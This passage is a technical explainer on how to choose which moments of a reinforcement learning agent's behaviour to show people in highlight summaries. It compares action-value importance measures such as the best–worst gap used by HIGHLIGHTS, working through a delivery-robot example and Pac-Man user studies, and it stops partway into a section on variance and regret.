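# How to choose which moments of a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour to show people

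## What a highlight summary is and what must be chosen

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. It may play a video game, steer a car or move a robot arm. Training produces a rule for choosing actions, which modern systems usually store in a neural network that people can't readily interpret, so a person judging the agent mostly has to watch what it does. A highlight summary is a small set of short clips that stands in for the full recording of the agent's behaviour. Because the clips are few, the viewer's opinion of the agent depends heavily on which moments they show.

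Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, gave two reasons for not showing people the whole recording instead of a summary. Much of what an agent does doesn't interest a viewer (their example is a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour), and people may give up on a long recording early or stop paying attention. Nor can anybody review every situation an agent might meet. A self-driving car acts on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and sensor readings, and Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, pointed out that even an experienced driver has never met or imagined many of the combinations.

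Showing an agent's play from the beginning until time runs out can mislead viewers. Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of pairs of agents playing a Pac-Man game and asked which agent should play on their behalf. The weakest agent had trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, while the strongest had trained for 2,000 games and averaged 3,826. Clips from the start of play misled viewers about this pair in particular, although the two agents should have been easy to tell apart. In their written explanations, viewers often described the stronger agent as risky, and Amir and Amir suspect that it took more chances early in the game.

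Research on better ways to choose moments is fairly recent, and there isn't much of it. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counts 13 that summarise an agent through sequences of behaviour and 8 that use important single states.

### States, actions and values

Most rules for picking moments use the terms of the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. In the notation of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it is a tuple $(S, A, P, r, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, where a state is the agent's situation at one time step, as the agent represents it. $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for that step. The discount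 factor, $\gamma$, is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1.

The probabilities in $P$ depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include everything that affects what happens next. If a robot's state left out the battery charge, the same action in the same corridor would lead to different outcomes depending on the charge, and the property would fail.

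A policy, $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may name one action outright or give each action a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 counts for 8.1 if it arrives two steps from now and about 1.2 if it arrives twenty steps from now.

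Two quantities built on this sum recur in nearly every selection rule. The state value $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s_t = s, a_t = a].$$

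The state value is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. If the agent always takes the same action in $s$, then $V(s)$ is that action's value. $Q$ is defined so that the agent returns to its usual behaviour after the one action being valued. When $Q$ is used to judge importance, a terrible value for an action therefore reflects the effect of a single slip, after which the agent can try to recover.

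No agent starts out knowing these numbers. Q-learning, a common algorithm, begins with guesses and corrects them from experience. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, the algorithm applies the update

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each correction goes. Suppose the present estimate is 6, the reward is 0, the best estimate in the next state is 10, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. This experience points to a value of 9, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 6.3. One visit barely shifts the number, so an estimate for a rare state can stay wrong for a long time. The correction also leans on another estimate, the one for the next state, and an error there travels backwards. (Strictly, Q-learning aims at the values of the best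 possible policy. These coincide with the agent's own action values once the estimates have settled and the agent acts on them.)

Large problems add another kind of error, because no table could hold a separate entry for every state. The Pac-Man agents in Amir and Amir's study computed $Q$ as a weighted sum of seven features, so two positions with the same features received the same values even if they differed in other ways. Other agents learn a policy and a value function together and keep no table of action values. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) worked with such agents in *Know your Trajectory*, so they had to fill in a table of $Q$-values from the agent's value function, first dividing any continuous states into discrete cells.

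The value-estimate error is the difference between the learned $Q(s,a)$ and the true value. It matters for highlight summaries because many selection rules rely on the $Q$-values of the agent being examined. Amir and Amir point out that an agent with little training has less accurate $Q$-values, so these rules may rank the states that people care about most as unimportant.

### The summarisation problem

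Amir and Amir start from execution traces, which record the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. From these traces, a method must choose a set of trajectories $T = \langle t_1, \dots, t_k \rangle$. Each trajectory is a run of $l$ consecutive states with their actions, $\langle (s_i, a_i), \dots, (s_{i+l-1}, a_{i+l-1}) \rangle$. The budget $k$ limits how much time and attention the viewer needs. They chose runs over single states because an action may mean little without its surroundings. For example, one second of a self-driving car's behaviour reveals almost nothing. In their experiments $k$ was 5 and $l$ was 40, so a viewer saw 200 steps of each agent.

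*Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) also allows for a version of the problem with no fixed budget, in which the method looks for the smallest summary that guarantees some property, such as covering the range of possible states. This version suits a safety inspector better than a casual user, because the inspector can specify the guarantee and accept whatever length results.

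There are about 2.8 trillion ways to place five non-overlapping clips of 40 steps in a trace of only 1,000 steps, too many to compare whole summaries one by one. Practical methods break the problem into three choices that discussions often fail to separate: how to score each state, how to put together the set, and which clip to show around each chosen state.

Each state gets a score, called its state importance, which the simplest methods compute from that state alone. Most of the disagreement in the literature is about this score.

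The composing rule turns scores into a set. The natural rule is to take the $k$ highest-scoring states, perhaps with a minimum distance between picks (Amir and Amir required 50 states). But if one kind of scene scores high every time it occurs, this rule fills the summary with near-copies of it. Amir and Amir therefore built a variant of their HIGHLIGHTS algorithm that uses the same score but requires a new state to score higher than the most similar state already in the summary, rather than the lowest-scoring one. When the two agents were hardest to tell apart, people identified the better one more often from the variant's clips than from the original's, and this gain came entirely from the composing rule.

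What viewers see of a chosen state depends on where the clip starts and ends. In Amir and Amir's 40-step clips, 29 steps came before the chosen state and ten came after it, so viewers mostly watched the approach. If a bad decision takes more than ten steps to do its damage, such a clip ends too early, however good the score used to pick the moment. Video also doesn't suit every agent. For an agent that gives investment advice, Amir and colleagues propose plots of market trends with the agent's actions listed beside them.

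Some methods score the whole run directly, and this changes the result. Clifford and colleagues compute an importance $I(s,a)$ at every step and rank each run $\tau$ by its average:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} I(s,a).$$

If a run's score is the average over its steps, a single dramatic moment can be missed. A run with one step that scores 50 and 99 steps that score 0 averages 0.5, so it ranks below a run in which every step scores 1. Their experiments also show that a score designed for single states may give odd results for whole runs. They collected runs of a simulated Moon lander throughout its training and ranked them by a standard score of how much the choice of action matters. The top five runs all hit the limit of 1,000 steps and earned an average reward of about 117. When they multiplied the score by an estimate of how near the lander was to its goal, the top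 five averaged 319 steps and a reward of 207. Each figure averages only five runs. They wanted to find the agent's best behaviour, and a person looking for its worst would want a different ranking.

### What the summary is for

Amir and colleagues named three uses for summaries in 2018: choosing between interchangeable systems, working alongside a system (as a surgeon does with a surgical robot), and deciding how much autonomy to give one. Their 2019 article adds finding blind spots. They expect the best summary to vary with the use.

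Someone choosing the better of two agents needs to see situations where the two behave differently. A clip of a narrow escape doesn't help if both agents would have escaped in the same way. Someone predicting an agent's actions needs clips that help them generalise to situations they have not seen. One family of methods picks these clips with an observer model, a computational model of how a person generalises from examples. Ordinary states matter a lot here because most of the predictions will be about them. Amir and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers may test prediction separately on common and important states.

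People who must know when to take over from an agent need a different summary. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, needs to see which situations the car handles badly and know roughly how often they arise. Someone looking for faults may care little about frequency, because a single disastrous mistake may be enough to reject the agent.

Nearly every kind of highlight summary misrepresents how common its moments are, because it shows only striking ones. Participants in Amir and Amir's study sometimes justified a choice by a single event, such as one agent being caught by the ghosts. Amir and Amir recommend showing viewers how likely each state is, so that they don't give one event too much or too little weight.

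Amir and Amir tested only the choice between agents, with a ten-cent bonus for each correct pick, so their results are direct evidence for that use of summaries and weaker evidence for the others. Viewers also seem to be poor judges of whether a summary has helped them. When participants compared the agent trained for 400 games with the one trained for 2,000, they chose correctly more often with selected clips than with random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir's explanation is that viewers do not know what a summary leaves out.

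### A delivery robot

A small example that can be checked by hand makes the differences between selection rules easier to see. A robot delivers parcels inside an office building. At each step it can go forward, left, right or back, and it receives reward for deliveries and heavy penalties for accidents and breakdowns. The table gives its learned action values in six states and how many times it visits each state in 1,000 steps. All the numbers are invented.

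| State | Forward | Left | Right | Back | Visits per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 800 |
| Junction with two good routes | 10 | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Narrow door | 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Stair edge | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | -50 | 30 |
| Dead battery | -50 | -50 | -50 | -50 | 6 |
| Unfamiliar room, estimated | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Unfamiliar room, true | 1 | 8 | 5 | -40 | (same visits) |

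In the corridor, the robot eventually makes a delivery whichever direction it takes. At the junction, forward and left are both good routes, while right and back are not useful. At the narrow door, only forward gets the robot through. At the stair edge, the robot falls if it goes back. When the battery is dead, no action makes any difference.

The robot's estimates are correct in five of the six states. They are wrong in the unfamiliar room, which it has visited too rarely to learn the values. There it favours going forward, which it estimates at 6, but forward is really worth 1 and left is worth 8. It rates going back only slightly below the other actions, although going back would be a disaster. A method that uses only the robot's own numbers has no access to the true values.

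Suppose the building's manager must decide whether the robot may run at night without supervision, and has time to watch two clips. Two moments picked at random would both come from the corridor about 64% of the time, and would include at least one of the three rarest states only about 8% of the time. Which two states would you show the manager?

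## The gap between the best and the worst action

One answer to the manager's question is to show the states where a wrong move would cost the robot most. In terms of action values, that means taking the highest value in a state and subtracting the lowest:

$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The best–worst gap is the difference in value between the best and worst actions available to the agent in a given state. It is zero when every action is worth the same, and large when at least one action is much worse than the best. Amir and Amir give the example of a driver, for whom choosing between two city turns with similar arrival times matters little, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. The gap has the same units as reward, so a gap of 60 means that the agent's expected discounted reward is 60 points lower if it takes the worst action and then returns to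 its normal behaviour than if it takes the best action.

For the delivery robot, the scores are:

| State | Best action | Worst action | Best–worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stair edge | 10 | -50 | 60 |
| Junction with two good routes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Narrow door | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar room, estimated | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Corridor | 10 | 9.7 | 0.3 |
| Dead battery | -50 | -50 | 0 |

With one clip per state, the manager would see the stair edge and the junction. Few people would dispute the stair edge, but the junction is harder to defend because it scores higher than the narrow door, even though it has two good routes and the door has only one. Clifford and colleagues object to the gap for this reason, as they consider a state with several good actions less critical than one where a single action is clearly best. The unfamiliar room ranks fourth on the robot's own estimates, but with the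 true values it would score 48 and rank second.

### A rule for giving advice

Researchers used the gap to decide when a learning agent should get help before anyone used it to choose what to show people. *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013) credits the measure to Clouse's doctoral thesis, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996). Clouse's learner asked a teacher for advice when it was unsure what to do. A small gap indicated that it was unsure, because its estimates hardly distinguished one action from another.

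Torrey and Taylor computed the same number from the teacher's values but interpreted it the opposite way, treating a large gap as a reason to give advice. Their teacher, an agent that had already mastered Pac-Man, watched a beginner and could name the right action on 1,000 steps, about half the length of one well-played game. The simplest plan gave advice in the first 1,000 states. The alternative saved it for states where the teacher's gap reached a threshold. In a typical game the gap peaked every so often and stayed low in between, which fits a game where a few moves win or lose a lot and most matter little.

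Saving advice for states with a large gap between the best and worst action worked slightly better than giving it all at the start, though the difference was not statistically significant for some pairings of teacher and student. Advice helped more when the teacher also knew which action the student intended and advised only when that action was a mistake. Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, so tuning may explain some of the small advantage of waiting for large gaps.

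Both readings of the gap make sense, because they rest on different action values. A small gap in a fully trained teacher's values is good evidence that the choice doesn't matter, but in a beginner's values it may only mean that the beginner hasn't yet learned the difference. Amir, Kamar and colleagues tested both readings on the same kind of Pac-Man student in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*. One version of the student asked for help when its own gap was above 50, and the other when its gap was below 30. Both learned faster than a student without advice, with no significant difference between them. The best rule in the comparison used the teacher's gap instead, correcting the student's mistakes wherever that gap exceeded 200. After 200 training games, its students averaged 3,056 points, against 2,688 for the next best rule.

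This result matters for highlight summaries because they use the gap of the agent being examined. That gap resembles the teacher's if the agent is well trained and the student's if it isn't. In this experiment, two opposite ways of reading the student's gap worked about equally well.

*Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Bulitko and Greiner, 2007) defines a similar score, but for training agents to concentrate on the decisions that matter rather than for teaching. For problems with two actions, a state's importance is the value of the better action minus the value of the other. The paper builds on a 2004 workshop paper, *Focus of attention in sequential decision making*.

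The example of someone who buys a car and then resells it shows why the gap between the best and the worst action matters. The buyer chooses the engine's condition, then the size, then the colour. A car with a good engine resells for between 1,000 and 1,030, and one with a poor engine for between 0 and 30. The gap between the best and the worst choice is 1,000 for the engine, 20 for the size and 10 for the colour. A buyer who goes wrong only on the engine agrees with the best policy in six of the seven possible states and earns 30. A buyer who is right only about the engine agrees with it in one state of seven and earns 1,000. Counting correct decisions would therefore favour the buyer who earns less.

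### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses the gap to choose clips while the agent plays. It evaluates each state when the agent reaches it, so it never stores a full recording. It keeps a queue of the best clips so far, each ranked by the gap of the state that triggered its selection. It also keeps a sliding window of the agent's most recent states and actions. In the published experiments, the queue held five clips, the window held 40 steps, and the agent played 50 complete games.

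1. It adds the new state and action to the window and drops the oldest pair if the window is full.
2. It computes the best–worst gap of the new state from the agent's own $Q$-values.
3. It accepts the state if the queue has a free place or if the state's gap is larger than the smallest gap in the queue. In the second case, the clip with the smallest gap leaves the queue.
4. After accepting a state, it starts a counter at 50 that falls by one per step, and it accepts nothing more until the counter reaches zero.
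5. Ten steps after accepting a state, it copies the window into the queue as that state's clip.

The waiting time keeps clips from overlapping. A wait of 40 steps, the length of one clip, would be enough, and a wait of 50 leaves at least ten unseen steps between two clips from the same game. But if a dull state enters the queue early, the wait can exclude an important one that follows it. The table below shows one run of the robot with a budget of two clips. At the steps not listed, the robot is in the corridor.

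| Step | State | Gap | What the algorithm does | Gaps in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corridor | 0.3 | Accepts it, because the queue is empty | 0.3 |
| 30 | Stair edge | 60 | Ignores it, because the counter is running | 0.3 |
| 51 | Corridor | 0.3 | Accepts it, because a place is free | 0.3, 0.3 |
| 120 | Junction | 10 | Replaces a corridor clip | 10, 0.3 |
| 140 | Stair edge | 60 | Ignores it, because the counter is running | 10, 0.3 |
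| 200 | Narrow door | 8 | Replaces the other corridor clip | 10, 8 |
| 260 | Stair edge | 60 | Replaces the door | 60, 10 |
| 400 | Stair edge | 60 | Replaces the junction | 60, 60 |

The algorithm missed the stair edge twice, but this did no harm because the robot came back to it. The manager would never have seen a dangerous state that the robot met only once, a few steps after an accepted corridor state. Fifty games make such a loss unlikely for common situations but not for rare ones. Amir and Amir select states as the agent acts to save time and memory, and they note that the method also works on recordings. With a recording, a program could rank all the states before applying the spacing.

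The table also ends with two clips of the same place. Once both gaps in the queue are 60, nothing else can enter, and the manager never sees the junction or the door. (The variant of HIGHLIGHTS that compares each new state with its most similar rival addresses this.)

The published pseudo-code doesn't clear the window or reset the counter when a new game starts. If Pac-Man dies four steps after an important state, an implementation that follows the pseudo-code literally would continue the clip into the start of the next game.

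### The first experiment with viewers

Amir and Amir recruited 40 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and first tested them on the rules of the game. Each participant judged nine pairs of summaries. They compared agents trained for 200 and 400 games, 400 and 2,000 games, and 200 and 2,000 games, seeing each pairing once with HIGHLIGHTS clips, once with clips from the start of play and once with random clips. The videos did not show the agents' scores, so viewers had to judge the play itself.

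The odds that people chose the better agent were 12.09 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. If people had been right half the time with random clips, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS clips. Amir and Amir follow a convention that treats an odds ratio of 2.38 as a small effect and anything above 5 as a large one.

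The large advantage over clips from the start of play is less impressive than the smaller one over random clips, because the early clips misled viewers about one of the pairs. Random clips are a fairer comparison, and against them HIGHLIGHTS had a statistically significant advantage only for the pair of medium difficulty, the agents with 400 and 2,000 training games. Amir and Amir argue that the agents with 200 and 400 games play too similarly for any summary to help much, while the agents with 200 and 2,000 games differ so much that random clips are enough. A second experiment, with 48 people, found an advantage over random clips for all three pairs.

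For the comparison with random clips, Amir and Amir report a chi-squared value of 6.93 with a $p$-value of 0.001, but with one degree of freedom, that value corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.008. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a chi-squared value of 6.96 with a $p$-value of 0.008. The result is significant either way, and the odds ratio is a better measure of the effect's size.

Viewers' explanations suggest that the clips helped by showing specific skills. People who compared the easier pairs using HIGHLIGHTS summaries usually mentioned something that an agent could do, such as eating ghosts. The strongest agent could escape the ghosts, reach a power pellet (which makes ghosts edible for a while) and then hunt them. Its HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this, but the clips from the start of play didn't, and only some of the random summaries did. Someone who sees one agent hunt ghosts and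 another only survive has a good reason to prefer the first. However, there were only three agents, and the HIGHLIGHTS clips of each appear to have been the same for every participant. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether 40 people agree about a few particular videos than of how well the algorithm would work with other agents or games.

Participants' confidence didn't follow their accuracy on the medium pair. For one of the other two pairs, they were more confident with random clips, and for the other with HIGHLIGHTS clips. Amir and Amir's text labels both of these as the easy pair, evidently by mistake, so it is unclear which result belongs to which. When asked which summary was more helpful, participants favoured HIGHLIGHTS, with a median rating of 6 out of 7 against clips from the start of play and 5 out of 7 against random clips, where 4 meant no preference. The preference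 was significant only for the strongest agent. Amir and Amir suggest that a weak agent has few skills for any summary to show, or that its less accurate $Q$-values lead HIGHLIGHTS to choose worse clips.

### One absurd action is enough

Suppose the robot's maker adds a fifth action, "shut down", which is worth -50 in every state because somebody has to come and restart the robot. The robot never takes this action, so its behaviour doesn't change. But the gap in the corridor rises from 0.3 to 60. The gap also rises to 60 at the junction and the narrow door, stays at 60 at the stair edge, and rises to 56 in the unfamiliar room. Four of the six states now tie for first place, so the ranking is almost useless.

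The gap depends on the value of the very worst action, however silly that action is. Amir and Amir list this among the limits of their method, because where a state offers many actions, the agent will never consider the worst one, so its value is a poor measure of what is at stake. This applies to many real systems. For example, a self-driving car on a motorway could turn the wheel hard and crash at any moment. With exact action values, an hour of uneventful motorway driving would therefore be full of "important" states, yet Amir and Amir use uninterrupted highway driving as their example of a summary that tells people very little.

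Even without an absurd action, states with more actions tend to score higher, because adding an action can widen the gap but never narrow it. If action values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap would be a third with two actions and three fifths with four. In Pac-Man, this gives places where corridors cross an advantage over places with only two available moves.

Li and colleagues remark in a footnote that one could extend their two-action score to more actions by taking the value of the best action minus that of the worst, but that their guarantees might then be too loose to be useful. With two actions, this gap is exactly the value lost by a mistake, but with 20 it is the value lost by the worst mistake, and most mistakes may lose far less.

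Using the gap also makes it harder to compare two agents. Which states count as important depends on each agent's own $Q$-values, so the two summaries may show different situations, such as one agent escaping a ghost and the other approaching a pellet. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance values of several agents, which would make the choice of scenes depend less on any one of them. The sizes of the gaps are not directly comparable between agents either. Multiplying every reward by ten during training would multiply every gap by ten and leave the best behaviour unchanged, so a gap of 60 in one agent and 600 in another may represent the same danger.

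### Crises without their causes

When the robot's battery is dead, every action is worth -50, so the gap is zero. The manager would surely want to know that the robot breaks down, but the subtraction cancels any loss that all the actions share, including the loss from the breakdown.

Finton (2018), in *When Do Differences Matter?*, shows such states more clearly in a toy problem. An agent pushes a puck left or right to keep it on top of a hill. If the puck slides into a wall, the agent receives a reward of -1 and the run ends. The pushes are weak compared with gravity on the steep slopes, so a stationary puck more than 0.54 metres from the top can't be saved, even though the walls are 2.4 metres away. Finton calls such states doomed. Near the middle of the safe region are "don't care" states, where either push is fine. The critical states lie along the edges of that region, where one push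 keeps the puck safe and the other dooms it.

The gap identifies Finton's critical states well. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.99 and that a wrong push at the edge leads to a crash 20 steps later. The right push is worth 0 and the wrong one about -0.82, so the gap is about 0.82. Once the puck is sliding, the agent can only affect how soon it crashes. If one push leads to a crash in 20 steps and the other in 21, the gap is about 0.008, a hundred times smaller. This ranking suits someone who wants to understand which decision mattered, but it gives almost no score to the slide and the crash, which are the evidence for someone who wants to know how the agent fails.

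Choosing moments by this gap also tends to miss the choices that lead up to a crisis. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for what they call strategic states. They group states that the agent's policy is likely to travel between, then pick states in each group that lie on many of the likely paths out of it, with a penalty for picking states close to one another. In a grid of four rooms connected by doors, the groups roughly matched the rooms and the strategic states were the doors. A person who sees the agent head for a particular door learns something about its plan.

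The gap wouldn't choose the doors, as a simple example shows. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always takes the shortest route. On open floor or in a doorway, the best move brings the agent one step closer to the goal and the worst takes it one step further away, so it arrives two steps later. When the goal is one move away, the gap is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. In a doorway eleven moves away, it is $0.9^{10} \times 0.19$, or about 0.07, which is less than the gap on an ordinary square ten moves away. The ranking depends only on distance from the goal, whether or not a square is a doorway. The same arithmetic applies to food in a game, and the states that Amir and Amir name as important in Pac-Man are those very close to ghosts and those with a chance to eat a power pellet or a ghost.

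Part of the reason is that $Q$ measures the value of taking one action and then returning to normal behaviour. Suppose the robot's charger is at the end of a five-step side passage that the robot never enters. At the mouth of the passage, turning in means taking one step towards the charger and then walking out again, so its value is almost the same as that of passing by. The gap is close to zero, even though the habit of passing by eventually drains the battery. The more consistently an agent follows a bad plan, the less it gains from any single step away from it, and the less important the decision looks.

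### Routine behaviour and the action taken

The robot spends 800 of every 1,000 steps in the corridor, which scores 0.3. For a person who wants to predict what the robot will do tonight, that leaves out most of the answer. It also leaves out small losses that happen again and again. Li and colleagues proved a formula that shows how much these can matter. They compare a policy $\pi$ with the best possible policy and write the expected reward it loses as

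$$L(\pi) = \sum_{s} G(s,\pi)\, d(s).$$

$G(s,\pi)$ is the amount the policy gives up in state $s$ by taking its own action instead of the best one, and $d(s)$ is the number of times it visits that state, with later visits discounted. The agent incurs a loss each time it departs from the best action. Adding up these losses along each path, averaging over all possible paths and grouping them by state proves the formula.

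So the total harm a fault does depends on the harm per visit and the number of visits, and the gap measures only the harm per visit. Li and colleagues drop $d(s)$ in their training method because a learning agent usually doesn't know it, but someone making a summary can count the visits in a recording. Multiplying each of the robot's gaps by its visits per 1,000 steps (and ignoring the discount) gives 1,800 for the stair edge, 1,000 for the junction, 480 for the narrow door and 240 for the corridor. The corridor now scores half as much as the door, whereas on the gap alone it scores less than a twentieth as much.

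Finally, the gap doesn't depend on the action the agent takes, because the formula uses only the best and worst actions. If an agent always takes the action with the highest $Q$-value, and its values are exact, then its policy is the best possible one (a standard result in reinforcement learning). Such an agent has no mistakes for a summary to reveal, and its high-scoring clips would show it acting correctly in dangerous places. The manager would see the robot stop short of the stairs, which is reassuring only about stairs. Clips chosen this way are better for confirming that an agent can handle a situation than for finding situations it can't handle.

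Clifford and colleagues tested how well the gap identifies good choices. They used the average gap to help select a run from their collection of training runs. For each step of that run, they made the agent take a different action and then let it continue as usual. In Acrobot, where a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip up to a certain height, the arm reached that height sooner in some of the altered runs than in the original. In the Moon lander game, the agent earned more reward in some of them. The selected runs therefore scored well on the gap but still contained choices that the agent could have improved. The reconstructed $Q$-values may partly explain this.

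## Other measures built from action values

The best–worst gap gives the cost of the worst slip an agent could make in a state. Other measures also start from the agent's best action but compare it with a less extreme alternative. One quantity underlies them all, the loss from an action:

$$\ell(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q^{\pi}(s,a') - Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The loss is zero for the best action, and the best–worst gap is the largest loss in the state.

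The best–second gap is the loss from the second-best action, so it gives the cost of choosing the nearest alternative:

$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \operatorname*{second\text{-}highest}_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) adopted it in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, which adapted HIGHLIGHTS to agents that play an Atari game from screen pixels.

The best–mean gap is the average loss over all the actions, the best one included. It gives the expected cost of choosing one action at random and then returning to normal behaviour:

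$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a).$$

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) defines a state as critical if the gap between its highest and mean action values exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose.

If a state offers only two actions, the choice between these measures hardly matters, because the best–second gap equals the best–worst gap and the best–mean gap is half of it. With three or more actions the rankings can differ, as they do for the delivery robot:

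| State | Best–worst | Best–second | Best–mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stair edge | 60 | 0.1 | 15.05 | 673.5 |
| Junction with two good routes | 10 | 0.1 | 5.03 | 24.8 |
| Narrow door | 8 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| Unfamiliar room, estimated | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Corridor | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Dead battery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the manager is shown two clips, the best–worst gap selects the stair edge and the junction, the best–second gap selects the door and the unfamiliar room, and the best–mean gap selects the stair edge and the door.

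The best–second ranking leaves out the stairs. Two actions there are worth 9.9, nearly as much as the best, and the score ignores every action below the second best, including the one that leads to a fall. The junction is left out for the same reason, since it has a second good route and the score ignores the two routes that are worth nothing. But only this ranking gives the manager a clip of the unfamiliar room, where the robot makes its one real mistake. This is mostly luck, because the robot's estimates show no sign of trouble in the room, and the room ranks second only because the best two actions are nearly tied almost everywhere else.

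The best–mean pair looks the most sensible, but its ranking depends on how bad the fall is. If falling were worth -10 instead of -50, the stair edge would score 5.05, less than the door.

### Actions that overlap or that the agent ignores

Huber and colleagues stopped using the best–worst gap because it did not work well in the Atari version of Pac-Man. The agent had at most four moves in the earlier Pac-Man experiments, but the Atari version has nine actions (the four directions, the four diagonals and doing nothing). They attribute the problem to overlap between some of these actions. "Left" and "up-left" often have the same effect, so an agent can ignore one of them. When they counted how often each agent chose each action, two of their three agents were clearly biased against some actions. An agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value, and the estimate may be arbitrarily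 low. The lowest of the nine values may then reflect only that the agent rarely tried that action.

The best–second gap avoids this problem. Adding the "shut down" action, worth -50 in every state, ruined the robot's best–worst ranking, but it doesn't change any of the best–second scores.

But overlapping actions create a different problem for the best–second gap. Suppose the robot can also go through the narrow door with a "forward-left" move worth 9.9. The door is as narrow as before, and three of the five actions still fail, yet the best–second gap falls from 8 to 0.1, while the best–mean gap falls only from 6 to 4.82. The same should happen in Pac-Man whenever "left" is the only escape from a ghost and "up-left" does the same thing. If the agent valued both actions accurately, they would tie and the escape would score zero. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries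 with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, report that the game turns each diagonal move into one of the four plain directions, and that agents often ignore the redundant actions completely and give them low values. So the best–second gap can work in this game partly because the agents undervalue the duplicates. Where someone knows which actions have the same effect, merging them before computing any score would be a cleaner solution.

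Researchers have not settled on one measure, even for the same environment. Septon and colleagues used the best–second gap for Pac-Man but kept the best–worst gap for a simulated motorway, where the car has five distinct actions (change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing). Amitai and Amir (2022) used the best–second gap for the motorway in *I Don't Think So*.

### The cost of acting at random

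The best–mean gap depends on both how many actions are bad and how bad they are. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a car on an open motorway, which can speed up or drift slightly without consequence, and the same car when the vehicle in front brakes hard. Suppose the car has 20 possible actions and loses 1,000 points if it crashes. On the open road, one action (a violent turn) causes a crash. When the vehicle in front brakes, 18 actions do, and only two strengths of braking avoid it. The best–worst gap is 1,000 in both situations. The best–second gap is zero in both, because at least one alternative is as good as the best action. Only the best–mean gap differs, at 50 on the open road and 900 in the emergency.

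This protection against a single terrible action is only partial. With the "shut down" action, the corridor's best–mean gap rises from 0.15 to 12.12, while the stair edge rises to 24.04 and the door to 16.8. The stair edge and the door still score highest, but the corridor now scores half as much as the stair edge, up from a hundredth. With a threshold of 5, the corridor would now count as critical.

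Random choice is also an odd standard for a trained agent, which hardly ever acts at random. If a state has nine bad actions that no trained agent would take, the best–mean gap is large even though the choice is easy. Such a state may still be worth showing to someone who doubts that the agent has learned the basics. This is close to the use Huang and colleagues had in mind, in which a person checks whether the agent does the right thing where it matters most.

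*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that uses the best–mean gap to list states from most to least critical and lets the user choose which to inspect. The interface also shows each state's value beside its criticality, which deals with a weakness that all the gaps share. The dead battery scores zero on every gap, but its value of -50 would stand out in the list.

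In one of their worked cases, a robot that can carry two boxes has learned to carry one at a time. When it walks past the second box, picking it up would lower the expected reward only slightly, according to the robot's own values. The best–second gap can't be larger than that difference, so a summary based on the gap would probably omit the state that shows the robot's strange habit.

### Variance and regret

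Amir and Amir named two other possibilities for future work, the variance of the action values and regret, without giving formulas. The natural version of the first is the ordinary variance over the actions in a state:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a}\left(Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s)\right)^2,$$

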